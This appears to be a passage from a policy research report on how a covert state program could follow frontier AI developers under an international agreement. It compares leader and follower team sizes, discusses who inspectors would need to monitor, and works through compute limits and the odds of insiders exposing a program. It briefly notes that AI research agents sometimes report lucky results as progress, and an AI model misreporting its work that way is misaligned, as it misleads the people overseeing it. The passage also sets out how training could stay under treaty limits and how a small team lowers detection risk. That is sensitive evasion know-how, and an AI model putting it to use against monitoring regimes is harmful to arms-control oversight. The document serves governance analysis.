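Leading companies probably gain the most from agents in a race. They can use their strongest models before releasing them, or never release them, and they have the most chips for agents to run experiments on. The lag of open-weight models also matters more here than it seems to. If the multiplier in *TasteVal* doubles every three months, an agent six months behind has only a quarter of the leader's multiplier. Compared with Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3, a follower's would be about 0.6, worse than the human experts. This rough estimate assumes that open-weight models trail as far in research as they do on general tests.

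A commercial follower can avoid most of that lag by paying for Claude or GPT, though it can't buy the models that leaders keep private. It also has to accept the seller's rules. For example, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks in *TasteVal*. A covert program could hardly send its code and training plans to an American company's servers, so it would have to use open-weight models, steal better ones or train its own.

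But a covert program aiming at a fixed level doesn't have to keep up with the leaders. It only needs agents good enough to do the work, and it could keep any open-weight model it had downloaded before an agreement took effect. It also needs less of the originality that agents have so far lacked, especially if the method is public. Agents are therefore a greater threat to a ceiling set well below the frontier than to a halt at the frontier.

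Agents also leave inspectors with fewer people to question. Scher points out that anyone can copy an AI system, and that it is much harder to detect than a human researcher. But he expects fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems closely than to monitoring people that way. This helps only where inspectors know which computers to monitor.

None of these tests measured how many employees an agent replaces. The results suggest that a follower could already give agents much of the programming, many of the small experiments and some of the decisions about which experiments to run. It would still want a few people who know enough to notice when an agent has reported a lucky result as progress or abandoned the right method too soon. It would also need engineers for the final training run, because none of these tests covered keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks.

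## Team sizes of first developers and followers compared

The best evidence on how many people it takes to follow comes from cases where a leader and a follower built nearly the same thing. Four such pairs have usable staff records. Two pairs built language models, and two built systems that predict the shapes of proteins and other molecules.

| First developer and follower | Core team | Time worked | Follower's delay | What the follower knew | Follower's result |
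|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) and OPT-175B (Meta) | 25 and 11 | 92 and 78 days | 23 months | Full paper, plus public training software | About equal |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) and RoseTTAFold (University of Washington) | 19 and 6 | Two years or more, and about seven months | 7 months | The outline in a conference talk | 80.3 against 90.2 |
| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind) and Boltz-1 (MIT) | 48 and 13, counting all authors | Not public, and four months | 6 months | Full paper with a detailed supplement, but no code | Close, probably slightly worse |
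| o1 (OpenAI) and R1 (DeepSeek) | 21 and 18 | Several years, and not public | 4 months | A product to test, but no full account of the method | About equal |

The follower's team was smaller in all four pairs, but "core team" means something different in almost every row. The GPT-3 and OPT-175B figures are an outsider's estimates of how many people developed and evaluated each model. The other figures come from the developers' own credits, which follow no common standard.

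### GPT-3 and OPT-175B

Rethink Priorities' 2022 case studies, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traced the spread of models like GPT-3. Meta's replication of GPT-3 is the cleanest of the four because Meta tried to copy the model as closely as it could. If everyone on both core teams worked for the whole project, OpenAI used 2,300 person-days and Meta used 858, or 37 per cent as many.

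Computing costs fell much further. By the same estimates, OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed runs, and Meta spent about $6 million. Better chips account for much of the difference, since the A100s that Meta used can be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's V100s. Meta's engineers could also use Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, two free software packages for training very large models. A team that started in 2022 without knowing about GPT-3 would have had the same chips and much of the same software, so we can't attribute the whole saving to following.

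In 2022 few organisations could build a model of GPT-3's class, as Meta did. Rethink Priorities was 85 per cent confident that no university, very small company, independent group or government laboratory had built a publicly known one on its own. The developers were all AI companies with more than $10 million, or partnerships that included one. For example, the company Hugging Face led the development of BLOOM, an open model, and French research agencies paid for more than $3 million of computing. The only other group that openly tried to replicate GPT-3 was EleutherAI, the largely amateur collective, and its 20-billion-parameter model did not match GPT-3.

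In the case studies, the main obstacle was getting access to computing, and the next was acquiring expertise, such as the ability to find faults in very large training runs. Running a finished model took much less skill. One excellent computer science graduate who had taken a course in language processing could probably have got BLOOM running within three months.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

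A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Every two years they test their methods in a contest called CASP by predicting structures that other scientists have worked out but not yet published. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest by a wide margin.

DeepMind had worked on protein structure prediction since 2016. According to *John Jumper*, the Gairdner Foundation's profile of the lead researcher, the company expanded the team in 2018 to redesign the system completely. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) published the method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, which has 34 authors. It credits 19 of them with equal contributions, including Demis Hassabis, who was running the company at the time.

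DeepMind's researchers gave a 30-minute talk at the conference, but for months afterwards they didn't say when other scientists would be able to use the system. Minkyung Baek, a researcher in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, told Endpoints News that the result made her feel she had just lost her job (*"They have shown that this is not some impossible thing"*). She and her colleagues then tried to build a similar system.

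In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) list five things they knew about AlphaFold 2 from the conference. It read the sequences of related proteins directly, while earlier systems had used statistics calculated from them. It used attention, as language models do, to connect distant parts of the chain. It passed information back and forth between two tracks, one for the sequence and one for a map of the distances between amino acids. It then adjusted the positions of the atoms in three dimensions, using a type of network whose output rotates with the molecule. Finally, DeepMind had trained all of this as a single network, using errors in the finished structure to correct every earlier stage.

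This was a generous hint, but as Epoch AI points out, the Washington team still didn't know the exact design, the formulas that scored the network's errors during training, or DeepMind's other training methods. The team tried many ways of passing information between the parts of the network. Its first success was a two-track design that did considerably better than the laboratory's previous system, and adding a third track for the three-dimensional structure improved the results again. The final system, RoseTTAFold, therefore differed from AlphaFold 2 in an important way. The team released it in June 2021, and both groups' papers came out on 15 July.

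RoseTTAFold was clearly better than every system in the 2020 contest except AlphaFold 2. The TM-score is the usual measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. Epoch AI read average scores of 80.3 per cent for RoseTTAFold and 90.2 per cent for AlphaFold 2 from a chart in the paper, so RoseTTAFold fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much.

Part of that gap may reflect computing resources rather than missing knowledge. DeepMind reported using several chips for days on a single prediction, whereas RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one ordinary graphics card, after searching for related proteins for about an hour and a half. Baek and colleagues also had too little computer memory to train on large proteins whole, so they trained on fragments. They used 64 chips for four weeks, which Epoch AI roughly estimates was about half of AlphaFold 2's training compute,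 though the estimate depends heavily on the assumed chip speed.

The size of the follower's team depends on which authors are counted. The RoseTTAFold paper has 32 authors, almost as many as DeepMind's, but only six developed the network. Many of the others supplied laboratory data or studied particular proteins. DeepMind's team was 1.1 times as large as the follower's if all authors are counted, and 3.2 times as large if DeepMind's 19 equal contributors are compared with the six developers.

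The difference in total work was probably larger than the difference in team size. If 19 people worked for two years and six worked for seven months, DeepMind used 38 person-years and the Washington team 3.5, a ratio of about 11. This is only a rough guide, because nobody has published how much of their time these people spent on the projects, and because DeepMind's extra work also produced a better system.

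The six developers were already experts. Baker's laboratory had built the second-best method in the same contest, so it had the data, the software and years of practice before DeepMind's talk. Baker also acknowledged the team's debt to DeepMind, and GeekWire quotes him as saying, "Our work is really based on their advances." The case is good evidence that an expert follower with an outline of the method can manage with a much smaller team, but it gives little indication of what six newcomers would have achieved.

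### AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1

AlphaFold 3 extended the method to combinations of molecules, such as a protein with a drug attached to it. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) described it in May, but Google did not release the code or the weights then. Scientists objected, and in November Google released both for non-commercial use.

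By then a group at MIT had nearly finished its own version, Boltz-1, which it published on 20 November. The work took four months, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*. Two graduate students led it with a research affiliate and two professors. The paper has 13 authors, compared with 48 for AlphaFold 3.

This team had much better information than the RoseTTAFold developers. In *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) say they started by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from its published supplement, which sets out the algorithms step by step. They also trained on about 270,000 predicted structures that OpenFold, another open project, had already generated. They then looked for improvements, such as changing the order of operations in one part of the network.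 Because a full training run took so much computing, they tested these changes on smaller versions of the model. The final run used about a quarter of the computing time that AlphaFold 3's did.

The two students couldn't learn everything they needed from the supplement. The public database of known structures is full of ambiguities, and one of the students, Jeremy Wohlwend, told MIT News that he spent many long nights on it. He said much of what he needed was domain knowledge that "one just has to acquire".

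The MIT team found that Boltz-1 was as accurate as AlphaFold 3. But *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) rates AlphaFold 3 as still better at predicting protein structures, and *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* rates even Boltz-2, the improved 2025 version, slightly below it. With Boltz-2, the small group of followers also added a feature that AlphaFold 3 lacks, the ability to estimate how strongly a drug binds to a protein.

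The MIT group finished sooner than the RoseTTAFold team and came closer to its target, as one would expect, since a full paper should help more than a talk. But the field also had better software and more open data in 2024 than in 2021, and the two targets weren't equally hard.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's credits for o1 list 21 "foundational contributors", followed by much longer lists of other staff. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) similarly lists 18 core contributors, followed by a long list of others. If we compare core teams, the ratio is 1.2 to 1, by far the lowest of the four pairs.

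According to the R1 credits, two of the 18, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, showed that a model could learn to reason at length when it was rewarded only for correct final answers. Their model, R1-Zero, became the basis for R1. Others improved the reinforcement learning algorithm, built the mathematics and coding tasks, or made the smaller distilled models.

Neither list includes everyone the result depended on. R1 started from DeepSeek-V3, which the company had already pretrained, and the 18 would have needed far more help to build that model first. OpenAI also started from an existing model, probably GPT-4o. The comparison is therefore between the people who added reasoning to a language model, a much smaller job than reaching o1's level from scratch.

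DeepSeek's staff seem to have been less experienced than OpenAI's, although not less able. In the 2024 interview with Yu, which ChinaTalk translated, Liang Wenfeng said that the team behind DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model, was mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students near the end of their studies, and people a few years out of university. He said none had returned from working or studying abroad. He also denied a rival's remark that he had hired geniuses, and more recently called his staff "a bunch of very ordinary people" (Royle, 2026, *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't*).

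The interview suggests that a follower can train its own experts instead of recruiting known ones, although graduates of China's best universities aren't ordinary recruits, and a founder may like to say that his company succeeded without stars. Training experts also takes time. Liang told Yu that DeepSeek's real protection against rivals was its team, whose members built up know-how as they worked. In mid-2024, he estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of that disadvantage to model design and training methods and half to data. By the time R1 came out six months later, DeepSeek's researchers had already built several large models.

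### Small companies that train from scratch

The entry requirements for training a large model have fallen a long way since 2022. Arcee AI, an American company with about 30 employees, released Trinity Large in January 2026. The model has 400 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion of them per token. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb given earlier. That is about four times as much compute as GPT-3 took and 40 per cent as much as DeepSeek-V3. Arcee said the whole family of models cost about $20 million over six months, including salaries.

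The figure of 30 is only a rough count of the people involved. It presumably includes Arcee employees who worked on sales and other products, and it leaves out the people at two other companies that did part of the work. DatologyAI prepared the data, and Prime Intellect supplied the chips. A state that wanted to keep the project inside one secret organisation would need its own people to do that work too.

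Arcee compared Trinity Large's base model with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which was nine months old and had not been at the frontier when it was released. Trinity Large was therefore probably a year or more behind the leaders. About 30 people and some contractors were able to train a large model that works, but this doesn't show that they could have matched the best models at the time.

Sarvam, an Indian company, has trained models with 30 and 105 billion parameters from scratch, on chips subsidised by the Indian government. It is a closer match to a state-backed follower than Arcee is. But its models were well short of the frontier, and its total staff doesn't reliably indicate the size of the training team because the company also makes speech and translation products.

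### Meta's slow pursuit

Meta had more of almost everything than these small companies or DeepSeek. In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said the company would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. Meta's Llama 3 paper, published that summer, credits several hundred people.

Llama 4, released in April 2025, was nevertheless a disappointment. It didn't include a reasoning model, although OpenAI had shown o1-preview seven months earlier and DeepSeek had published its method in January. Meta had also announced a much larger version, Behemoth, but Epoch AI mentions reports that the company discussed abandoning it in favour of a closed model.

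Meta still had plenty of researchers, but its loss of experienced ones may be part of the explanation. The first Llama paper, published in 2023, had 14 authors, and 11 of them had left Meta by May 2025. Several had gone to Mistral AI and presumably took a good deal of tacit knowledge with them.

Meta then tried to buy the expertise it lacked. In June 2025 it paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. At least three of o1's 21 foundational contributors joined the new laboratory, and one of them, Shengjia Zhao, became its chief scientist.

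Meta's laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after opening. The model ranked far above Llama 4 on Artificial Analysis's general index, but behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta, once the best-known publisher of open-weight models, kept the weights private. By December, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison came from Amazon.

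The improvement after the hiring suggests that experienced people matter a great deal. But Meta changed its leadership, organisation and spending at the same time, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the recruits. The earlier failure shows more clearly that hundreds of staff and a vast supply of chips were not enough to keep up, even with R1's method published.

Meta matched GPT-3 in 2022 with a core team of 11 people. GPT-3 was a fixed target, two years old and well documented, whereas in 2025 Meta was trying to catch competitors who were still improving.

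Other well-supplied developers besides Meta have struggled to turn resources into results. Google needed about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM, as described earlier. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size, which would mean xAI got less out of its chips than its competitors did. None of these companies published a count of the people who worked on the slow or disappointing model, so the table has to omit them, which makes following look easier than it is.

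### Why the ratios mislead

Most failed projects leave no public record, which is a serious problem for any comparison of team sizes. Of the two open attempts to replicate GPT-3 by 2022, one succeeded. If that rate was typical and each attempt took 11 people, followers needed 22 people per success, close to OpenAI's 25. But OpenAI's figure also leaves out failures, and followers avoid many failures because they already know the result is possible. A full count would therefore probably favour followers more than the simple ratio of team sizes does, but we don't have the data to make one.

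Credits also tend to leave out the earlier work a project builds on. AlphaFold 2's 19 equal contributors built on two years of earlier work at DeepMind, and RoseTTAFold's six developers built on their laboratory's previous system. The R1 list leaves out much of the work on V3. A new organisation that had to repeat these earlier steps would need a larger core team or more time.

A leader's breakthrough can also come from very few people. The transformer paper has eight authors. Wang and Guo together produced the central result behind R1-Zero, and one young researcher had the idea for MLA, DeepSeek's memory-saving method. Comparing only these small groups with a follower's team could understate the labour that leading takes, because their organisations also paid for ideas that failed, and nobody could have known in advance which researchers would succeed.

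Later followers also had better chips and software, which reduce the work for both leaders and followers. This probably affects the comparison between GPT-3 and OPT-175B most, because they were 23 months apart, while the other pairs were four to seven months apart.

These figures also do not show the smallest team that could have done the work. Rethink Priorities estimated that an average project to build a GPT-3-like model spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a plausible range from 3 to 81 times. A company with those costs has little reason to save on staff, and an extra engineer who prevents one failed run may save it more than the engineer's salary. A program trying to stay hidden would have a strong reason to keep its team small.

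Allowing for these caveats, the pairs suggest that a follower needs a core team between about a quarter of the leader's size and the same size. A third to a half seems the best guess for a follower that has a good outline or a full paper. The saving in total work may be larger, perhaps threefold for OPT-175B and up to about tenfold for RoseTTAFold, because followers also finished sooner. None of the pairs comes close to Hassabis's factor of 100. The successful followers had core teams of roughly five to 18 people, all working in organisations that already had relevant experience.

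## Whom a monitor would have to watch

Inspectors who look for a covert program through its staff need to know which people to follow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, puts most AI chips under inspection, and bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable.

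### The case for tracking researchers

Chip inspections alone couldn't enforce the ban on research. Barnett found that researchers developed about half of the methods behind two leading open models on hardware no faster than eight H100s, and Scher considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. The draft therefore has inspectors interview people who once worked on banned topics or now work on related ones. They would also track these people's employment, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. *Article IX*, another version of the text, would also have inspectors track researchers' whereabouts.

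The proposal depends on expertise being scarce. Scher argues that few people have the skills to advance the frontier, so the number worth watching stays manageable for as long as people do most of the research. His overall estimate is tens of thousands. Scher and colleagues give these figures for different groups:

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief, and one executive's estimate |
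| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | Six developers' credits list 2,708 people, and other companies publish no usable lists |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | An estimate of attendance |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | About a million | Ten companies employ 896,000 |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | For example, 4.8 million people have taken one popular online course |

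The 5,000 figure is rough. Google's credits for one model supply 1,135 of the 2,708 names, and such lists include people who did only a small part of the work. Scher and colleagues nearly doubled the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, and most AI companies have probably grown since.

David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in a 2025 interview that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to spend a huge computing budget on building a frontier model. He was judging who should lead a very expensive project that might fail, so his figure is little help in estimating how many people could repeat a project that has already succeeded. Few of the young recruits who built DeepSeek's V2 model could have been on a list like Luan's when the company hired them.

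### Who joins the list if following is enough

A covert program that only had to follow could recruit from a much larger group. That group would include engineers at small companies such as Arcee, which has already trained a model with more computing power than the draft agreement allows. It would also include former staff, such as the researchers who wrote the first Llama paper and have since left Meta. They may remember enough to save a new team months of failed runs.

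Some of these people have worked directly on a large final training run, and there may not be many of them. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. If 20 to 50 people worked closely on each run, and allowing for people who worked on several runs halves the total, then between 500 and 2,500 people had this experience. The team sizes are guesses, but a monitor could probably keep track of everyone who had done the job before.

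But a state can also train new people, who could practise on smaller models first, as EleutherAI's volunteers did. To catch a program that takes the time to do this, a monitor would have to watch both the people who already know the work and those who could learn it. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many people that is. The next table gives rough guesses, based on the figures above and on what each kind of program requires.

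| What the program does | Who could do it | Possible number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Goes beyond the strongest known model | Leading researchers and experienced engineers | Hundreds to a few thousand |
| Repeats a large training run | Also good engineers and graduates with a year or more to practise | Tens of thousands |
| Trains an open-weight model further on a stronger model's outputs | Engineers who have adapted a model before | Perhaps hundreds of thousands |
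| Runs a downloaded model | Competent software developers | Millions |

A program wouldn't need many of them, so a state could leave every famous researcher in place and still have thousands of candidates. But a team of only unknown graduates, with no experienced organisation behind it, would probably take longer and waste more computing power, so a state in a hurry would want at least a few people from the shorter list.

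### What the violator has to gain

A halt at the frontier would let any state build a model as strong as the best one known, so a violator would gain only by going further. It could discover a better method, or it could run a known method with more computing power than anyone has used before. A run that large would be very hard to hide. Discovering a better method takes the scarce people in Scher's argument, and often large experiments as well.

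The short list could grow, though. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, describes a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development together. One reader asked what would happen if the pause began at the level of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. China would presumably build its own equivalent, and if the deal then collapsed, dozens of laboratories might be able to go further instead of one or two. Each laboratory that legally catches up trains more people who could help break the pause.

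If a capability ceiling is set below the frontier, a violator can gain by following work that others have already done. Its engineers don't need to discover anything, so a monitor that watches only the people most likely to make discoveries could miss the program.

Several of the 28 checks that Scher proposes look for novelty, so they would miss a follower too. For example, inspectors would search the code of training runs on declared chips for unfamiliar methods, and test models for improvements they can't explain. The code search is a good defence against a state that tests new ideas on a few hidden chips and then needs a large declared cluster to use them. A follower that used DeepSeek's published method, though, would have nothing unfamiliar in its code. Inspectors could still catch it by the size of its training run, but only if they knew about the chips.

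### The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP

The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²². It also bans further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. By Scher and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the main limit. A violator could do a run of that size in a year with about 320 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, plus more chips for experiments. The violator wouldn't need any of the 150 people on Luan's list, since DeepSeek has described the method and a company as small as Arcee has managed a run a third as large.

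Copying R1 itself would be pointless, because anyone can download it and the draft lets people keep using existing models. A violator would more likely want to match a closed model such as Claude Fable 5.2, whose weights it can't get. That is still following, but the target is much harder to match and the methods are less public. The pool of suitable staff therefore depends on both the limit and how far above it the program aims.

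A limit on computing power is also an imprecise capability ceiling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, developers could match R1 within the limit about 15 months after its release, since

4 × 10²⁴ / 3^1.26 ≈ 10²⁴

Here 1.26 is the time in years. R1 came out in January 2025, so by this estimate a developer could legally train its equivalent as early as 2026. To prevent this, the draft would ban research into better methods, but the ban can't remove methods that are already public when the agreement takes effect.

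Distillation could stay within the limits as well. Distilling R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters takes about 4 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb given earlier implies

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is less than a tenth of the amount that requires approval. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to 16 H100s outside inspected facilities, and under their assumptions about speed, such a group could finish the training in about 14 hours. A few engineers could therefore bring an open-weight model closer to a stronger one without breaking any limit on training, if they could still collect the stronger model's answers.

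Scher and colleagues have a partial answer to this, because they deliberately set the limit below the level they considered dangerous, to leave room for error. If the danger begins beyond anything yet built, a state that secretly matched R1 would break the agreement without threatening anyone, and the people to worry about would again be the few who can advance the frontier. This defence weakens the longer states wait to sign. The limit was only slightly below the leading models of August 2025, but the frontier has moved a long way since, so a follower could now go much further past the limit before it had to discover anything.

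### Programs that follow first and lead later

A covert program might follow at first to lead later. It could use published methods to build a model that is good at AI research, then run many copies of it to look for better methods. The first stage needs competent engineers, and the second might need very few people. Scher writes that most AI research now requires both human experts and computing power, but that once AI systems are good enough at research, a covert program would need only the computing power. A monitor who watched the leading researchers could miss both stages.

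The agents described earlier aren't at that point, so a program that started its second stage today would still need experienced people to check the agents' work, though probably fewer each year.

In one branch of the scenario in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a secret Chinese project advances slowly because it lacks chips. It has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, when the world has about 200 million. One reader was baffled that the project took more than ten years to make the progress an open race would have made in about one year, especially since its researchers could read all the published research. The authors answered that computing power drives most progress and that the project has far too little of it. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan, the authors also say that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

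Their answer applies mainly to a program trying to overtake everyone else. A program seeking a fixed capability, such as a model good at breaking into computer systems, doesn't have to keep pace. It can spend several years on the first stage and never begin the second.

### Openness helps monitors and followers

Inspectors could judge what researchers were doing much more easily if they could read all of the research. The AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing AI companies to be more open, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Leading developers would publish nearly all of their code, methods and experiments as they worked, but withhold the models' weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive details. Each government could then see what the other country's companies were doing, and object.

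Ajeya Cotra of METR, the evaluation organisation, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attraction of making all research public is that outsiders could inspect it themselves, and experts at rival companies would be quick to point out violations. She had just led a study of whether AI companies might lose control of their systems. Her team had to decide in advance what to ask and justify each question by its connection to that risk. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

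A covert program could read it all too. The AI Futures Project's very rough guess is that about 67 per cent of new methods would leak to covert programs under full openness. If researchers worked inside secure sites and inspectors released edited reports, it expects about 47 per cent to leak. The share falls to about 14 per cent if the researchers can't leave the site or communicate with anyone outside, which few would accept. In *AI 2040*, researchers come close to building models that keep learning after their release, and companies worldwide notice at once. The scenario acknowledges that the breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

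The project accepts this drawback because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert programs. It also expects openness to reduce the number of new methods. Companies would have less reason to pay for research that rivals could copy immediately, so most progress would come from adding chips, which openness wouldn't give a covert program. Readers objected that being first would still be valuable, and that researchers like to publish. A member of the project's team conceded in a podcast that regulation, not openness, would have to account for most of the slowdown in research. Another objection was that new methods might make existing open-weight models dangerous, and by then nobody could withdraw the models or the methods.

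Scher and colleagues take the opposite approach, with a draft that forbids states to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. This would deprive followers of new hints, but also inspectors of a source of information. Scher points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, routinely searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared work. A follower that publishes nothing would leave no such signs under either approach.

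One critic of the AI Futures Project wanted to require security clearances for researchers and keep Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories at all times. Another reader replied that both governments would then learn of any major discovery and could use it in secret. Every inspection system has this problem, because inspectors who understand a new method well enough to judge whether it is legal can also describe it to engineers at home. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe the conflict between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They rely mainly on checking chips, which they consider easier to control than data or methods, and treat controls on personnel as one component among many.

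How much openness matters depends on the rule. If the rule sets a ceiling well below the frontier, followers already have most of the hints they need, and secrecy would do little to stop them. A halt that also stopped research would leave almost nothing new to publish. The conflict is greatest in plans like the AI Futures Project's, where research continues and followers can learn from each advance.

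Cotra thinks full openness is unlikely, because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system of outside auditors, some working inside the companies. These auditors would learn a lot about the companies that let them in, but nothing about undeclared programs.

### The cost of a long list

Suppose inspectors interview everyone on the list once a year, and each interview takes two inspector-days, including preparation. An inspector who works 200 days a year could interview 100 people. It would take 50 inspectors to cover the 5,000 staff of top companies and 700 to cover the 70,000 conference attendees, which is expensive but possible. Covering ten million people with basic skills would take 100,000 inspectors.

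False alarms would be a bigger problem. Suppose 30 people on the list belong to a covert program, and a screening interview raises suspicion about 80 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else.

| People on the list | Program members flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 24 | 50 | 32% |
| 70,000 | 24 | 700 | 3% |
| 10 million | 24 | 100,000 | 0.02% |

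With the shortest list, investigators could look closely at all 74 suspects, but with the longest they would have to investigate 100,000 innocent people to find 24 guilty ones. The error rates are invented, and real interviews could easily do worse. Scher suggests research into lie detection, but notes that scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Interviews would also miss anyone the program hired who wasn't on the list.

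Monitors would also have to follow people after they changed jobs. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. A reader of the AI Futures Project's plan quoted a report in *The Economist* that former ASML engineers in China had completed a prototype of such a machine in 2025. The prototype hadn't yet produced working chips. ASML said it couldn't control where former employees worked, although it had sometimes taken legal action over stolen secrets. An inspectorate might be better able to track them, but it would need records from every country where they might settle, including the one it suspected.

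Even vetting a single organisation is hard. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* considers what a secret American AI project would require. Investigators might interview applicants' friends and relatives, and security staff would keep monitoring anyone hired. By some measures nearly half of the best AI researchers come from China, so investigators might be unable to complete many of the background checks. A treaty inspectorate could face the same difficulty with a much longer list of people, and would be under pressure to treat nationality as grounds for suspicion.

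Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. But Scher and colleagues argue that uncontrolled development threatens freedom more, because it could let perhaps one to ten people control superintelligence. They also propose safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and control by several countries. Their argument is more convincing if monitoring covers a few thousand specialists, who could receive compensation and legal protection, than if it covers millions of programmers who have never trained a large model.

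Governments have paid specialists before. In 1994 several of them set up the International Science and Technology Center, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Paying people $350,000 a year, roughly what junior researchers earn at OpenAI and Anthropic, would cost $1.75 billion a year for 5,000 people and $24.5 billion for 70,000, though most of the 70,000 would presumably accept less.

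Criminal penalties might leave fewer people willing to take part. Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. That seems plausible for companies and universities, but a state running a covert program can promise not to prosecute its staff, or force them to take part. It could also pressure them in interviews, because the draft allows an official from a researcher's own country to be present.

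Rewards for whistleblowers avoid some of these problems, because inspectors don't need to know in advance who might come forward. Scher's model for these rewards is an American program for reporting financial crimes, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar reward could lead a young engineer unknown to inspectors to come forward, as long as they knew what the project was for and had a safe way to report it.

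## How the size of a covert project affects the chance of detecting it

Anyone who knows about a covert program might reveal it, on purpose or by accident, so the risk of exposure grows with the number of people who know and the time they have to talk. The simplest model gives every insider the same probability p of exposing the program in a given year, and assumes that insiders act independently. The chance that at least one of N insiders exposes it within T years is then

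P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)

Nobody has measured p for a covert AI program, so both values below are assumptions. The program lasts three years.

| Insiders | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4% | 36% |
| 1,500 | 36% | 99% |

Making the team ten times smaller has the same effect as making each member ten times less likely to talk. At the lower value of p, it cuts the risk from about one in three to about one in 23.

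In this model, the risk of detection depends only on the number of person-years. A team of 150 working for three years runs the same risk as a team of 450 working for one, so using fewer people for longer lowers the risk only if the total work also falls. Recorded savings in total work are therefore a better guide here than savings in team size. Meta needed 37 per cent as many person-days to copy GPT-3 as OpenAI needed to build it. The same saving would cut the 36 per cent risk to about 15 per cent, and the roughly elevenfold saving for RoseTTAFold would cut it to 4 per cent. The smaller team in the table therefore corresponds to the most favourable case for a follower.

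Builders and data-centre operators are insiders too. Suppose the program has 1,000 of them, each with a p of 0.0001. Cutting the researchers from 1,500 to 150 then lowers the risk only from about 53 to 29 per cent. A follower needs almost as many of these builders and operators as a leader if its program needs a data centre of the same size.

### Estimating p from exposed conspiracies

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p from real cases. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have come to light long ago. His formula for the chance of exposure after t years is slightly different:

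L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

It gives similar answers to the simpler model for the team sizes and values of p used here. Grimes took three American scandals, assumed that the chance of exposure had reached one half by the time each became public, and solved for p.

| Case | Insiders assumed | Years until exposure | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
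| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
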